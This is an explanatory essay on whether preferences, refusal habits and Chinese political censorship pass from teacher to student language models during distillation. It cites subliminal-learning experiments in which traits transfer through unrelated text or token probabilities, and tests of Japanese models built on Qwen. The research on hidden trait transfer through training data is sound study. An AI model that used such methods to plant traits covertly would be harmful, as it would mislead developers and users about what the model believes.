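The results changed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students whose teacher came from the same model had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer came directly through the probabilities of animal names. A teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text about something else, and the effect shrank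 sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the calculation.

This route is easier for an American company with a Chinese teacher model than for a Chinese company with an American one. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can see the probabilities it gives every token, while a Chinese company that sends questions to Claude normally gets only text.

Most of these experiments concern favourite animals. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied how models respond to harmful requests, which is closer to censorship. They altered the behaviour of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 teachers and trained students only on the teachers' harmless answers. Once the alteration to Llama 2 was strong enough, its students picked up about a quarter to a third of it. A tendency to refuse or comply can evidently pass through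 data that contains no harmful requests.

Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose can carry more hints of a preference than numbers can, and it is closer to what companies use for distillation. CTGT's result is therefore reassuring about training on finance problems, but less reassuring about training on a large collection of DeepSeek's essays and conversations.

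### Models built on Chinese weights

CTGT's student started from OpenAI's weights and was trained on only some of DeepSeek's output. Semafor's article describes it as created from DeepSeek's open-source model, which makes the finding sound broader than it is. Many companies do something different and continue training a Chinese model's own weights. Semafor's example is the American coding company Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi.

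The distillation formula applies here too, but the absence of political questions has the opposite effect. If a Japanese company trains Qwen on contracts and customer emails, the loss doesn't depend on what the model says about Taiwan, so the training doesn't push it to change its answer. A model built on Qwen may therefore keep censorship that an American student would have to learn.

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested models that Japanese companies had built on Qwen. They asked the models 300 questions in Simplified Chinese from a practice set for China's official chatbot test, on subjects such as overthrowing the government and dividing the country. They then counted the answers that contained stock phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

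| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% |
| 4 Japanese models built on Qwen | 11.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% |

The four models in the Japanese average varied widely, scoring 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%. The Llama average comes almost entirely from one model, which scored 21.3%. Some of the questions are requests for help with spreading false information or causing panic, so a refusal doesn't always indicate Chinese censorship. The 11% score alone would be weak evidence that that model inherited anything from Qwen.

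The wording of the answers is more convincing evidence. The model that scored 11% wrote that "Taiwan is an inseparable part of China" and that Beijing opposes all separatism. The model that scored 35.7% called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". A Japanese company is very unlikely to have added such sentences. The Taiwan answer, in Ito and Takaguchi's translation, contains none of the phrases they counted, so their percentages probably understate what these models inherited.

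Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why two of the models had lost these habits and two had not, because all four had received further training on Japanese text. One possible reason is that companies can start from either Qwen's base model or its finished assistant. If Alibaba adds most of the censorship in post-training, a company that starts from the base model would avoid much of it. Readers can't check this because Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four models they tested.

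They also found 19 open models that Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. Some of these count as "domestic base models" in Japanese government projects, a label that gives users no reason to check the models' answers about Taiwan.

### From American teachers to Chinese students

The same reasoning applies when the teacher is American and the student Chinese. Qwen and DeepSeek did not start from the weights of Claude or GPT, and their developers normally see only those models' text. Qwen is therefore unlikely to have picked up American views on divorce through subliminal learning from unrelated Claude output such as bug fixes. Most of the exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 concerned coding and agents, and CTGT's result suggests that such narrow material passes on little besides the skill it demonstrates.

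However, censorship appears in far fewer answers than a chatbot's moral tone does, which makes the comparison partly misleading. A developer can easily collect 100,000 examples without including any censored answers, but moral tone appears whenever a user mentions a boss, a parent, a child or a mistake. To use invented figures, if one answer in 10,000 touches on a subject China censors and one in 20 contains advice about how to treat people, a set of 100,000 answers would include 10 of the first kind and 5,000 of the second. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, censored answers on a single subject had a large effect when they made up only 1% of the training examples.

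However, a student model probably learns less from each of those 5,000 answers than from one of R1's stock paragraphs about Taiwan. The student models in Naseh et al. learned a fixed refusal more reliably than varied official-line answers, and moral advice varies much more than either. The effect of moral advice may also be harder to detect, because Qwen's moral answers already resemble Claude's. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS gave very different answers to political questions, so any transfer would have been easy to see.

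Casademunt and colleagues' control experiment with Alpaca is the best evidence that an American teacher's general tone can affect a Chinese student. An OpenAI model's answers made Qwen more truthful about censored subjects, but DeepSeek's answers to the same requests did not, so the difference must have come from the answers. According to the paper's main text, DeepSeek's answers made Qwen less honest, while according to the appendix they made little difference.

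The OpenAI answers may have passed on some values, as the researchers suggest. But they also came from an older model, and their style may have been so unlike Qwen's that training on them disrupted the censorship. DeepSeek's answers are probably closer to Qwen's own and would disrupt it less. Training Qwen on answers from an older Chinese model would help separate these explanations. If style alone explains the effect, those answers should also make Qwen more honest.

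A direct test of whether moral values pass from teacher to student needs a teacher whose values clearly differ from the student's. Researchers could train an American model to answer the surveys from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* as the average Chinese respondent did, then have it write computer code, customer service replies and personal advice. They could train three copies of Qwen, each on one kind of text, and give each copy the surveys. If only the copy trained on personal advice moved towards the Chinese answers, a developer that trained its model on Claude's code would probably pass on few of Claude's moral values. If the customer service copy moved as well, much more of the text that Chinese developers are accused of collecting could have shaped their models' values.
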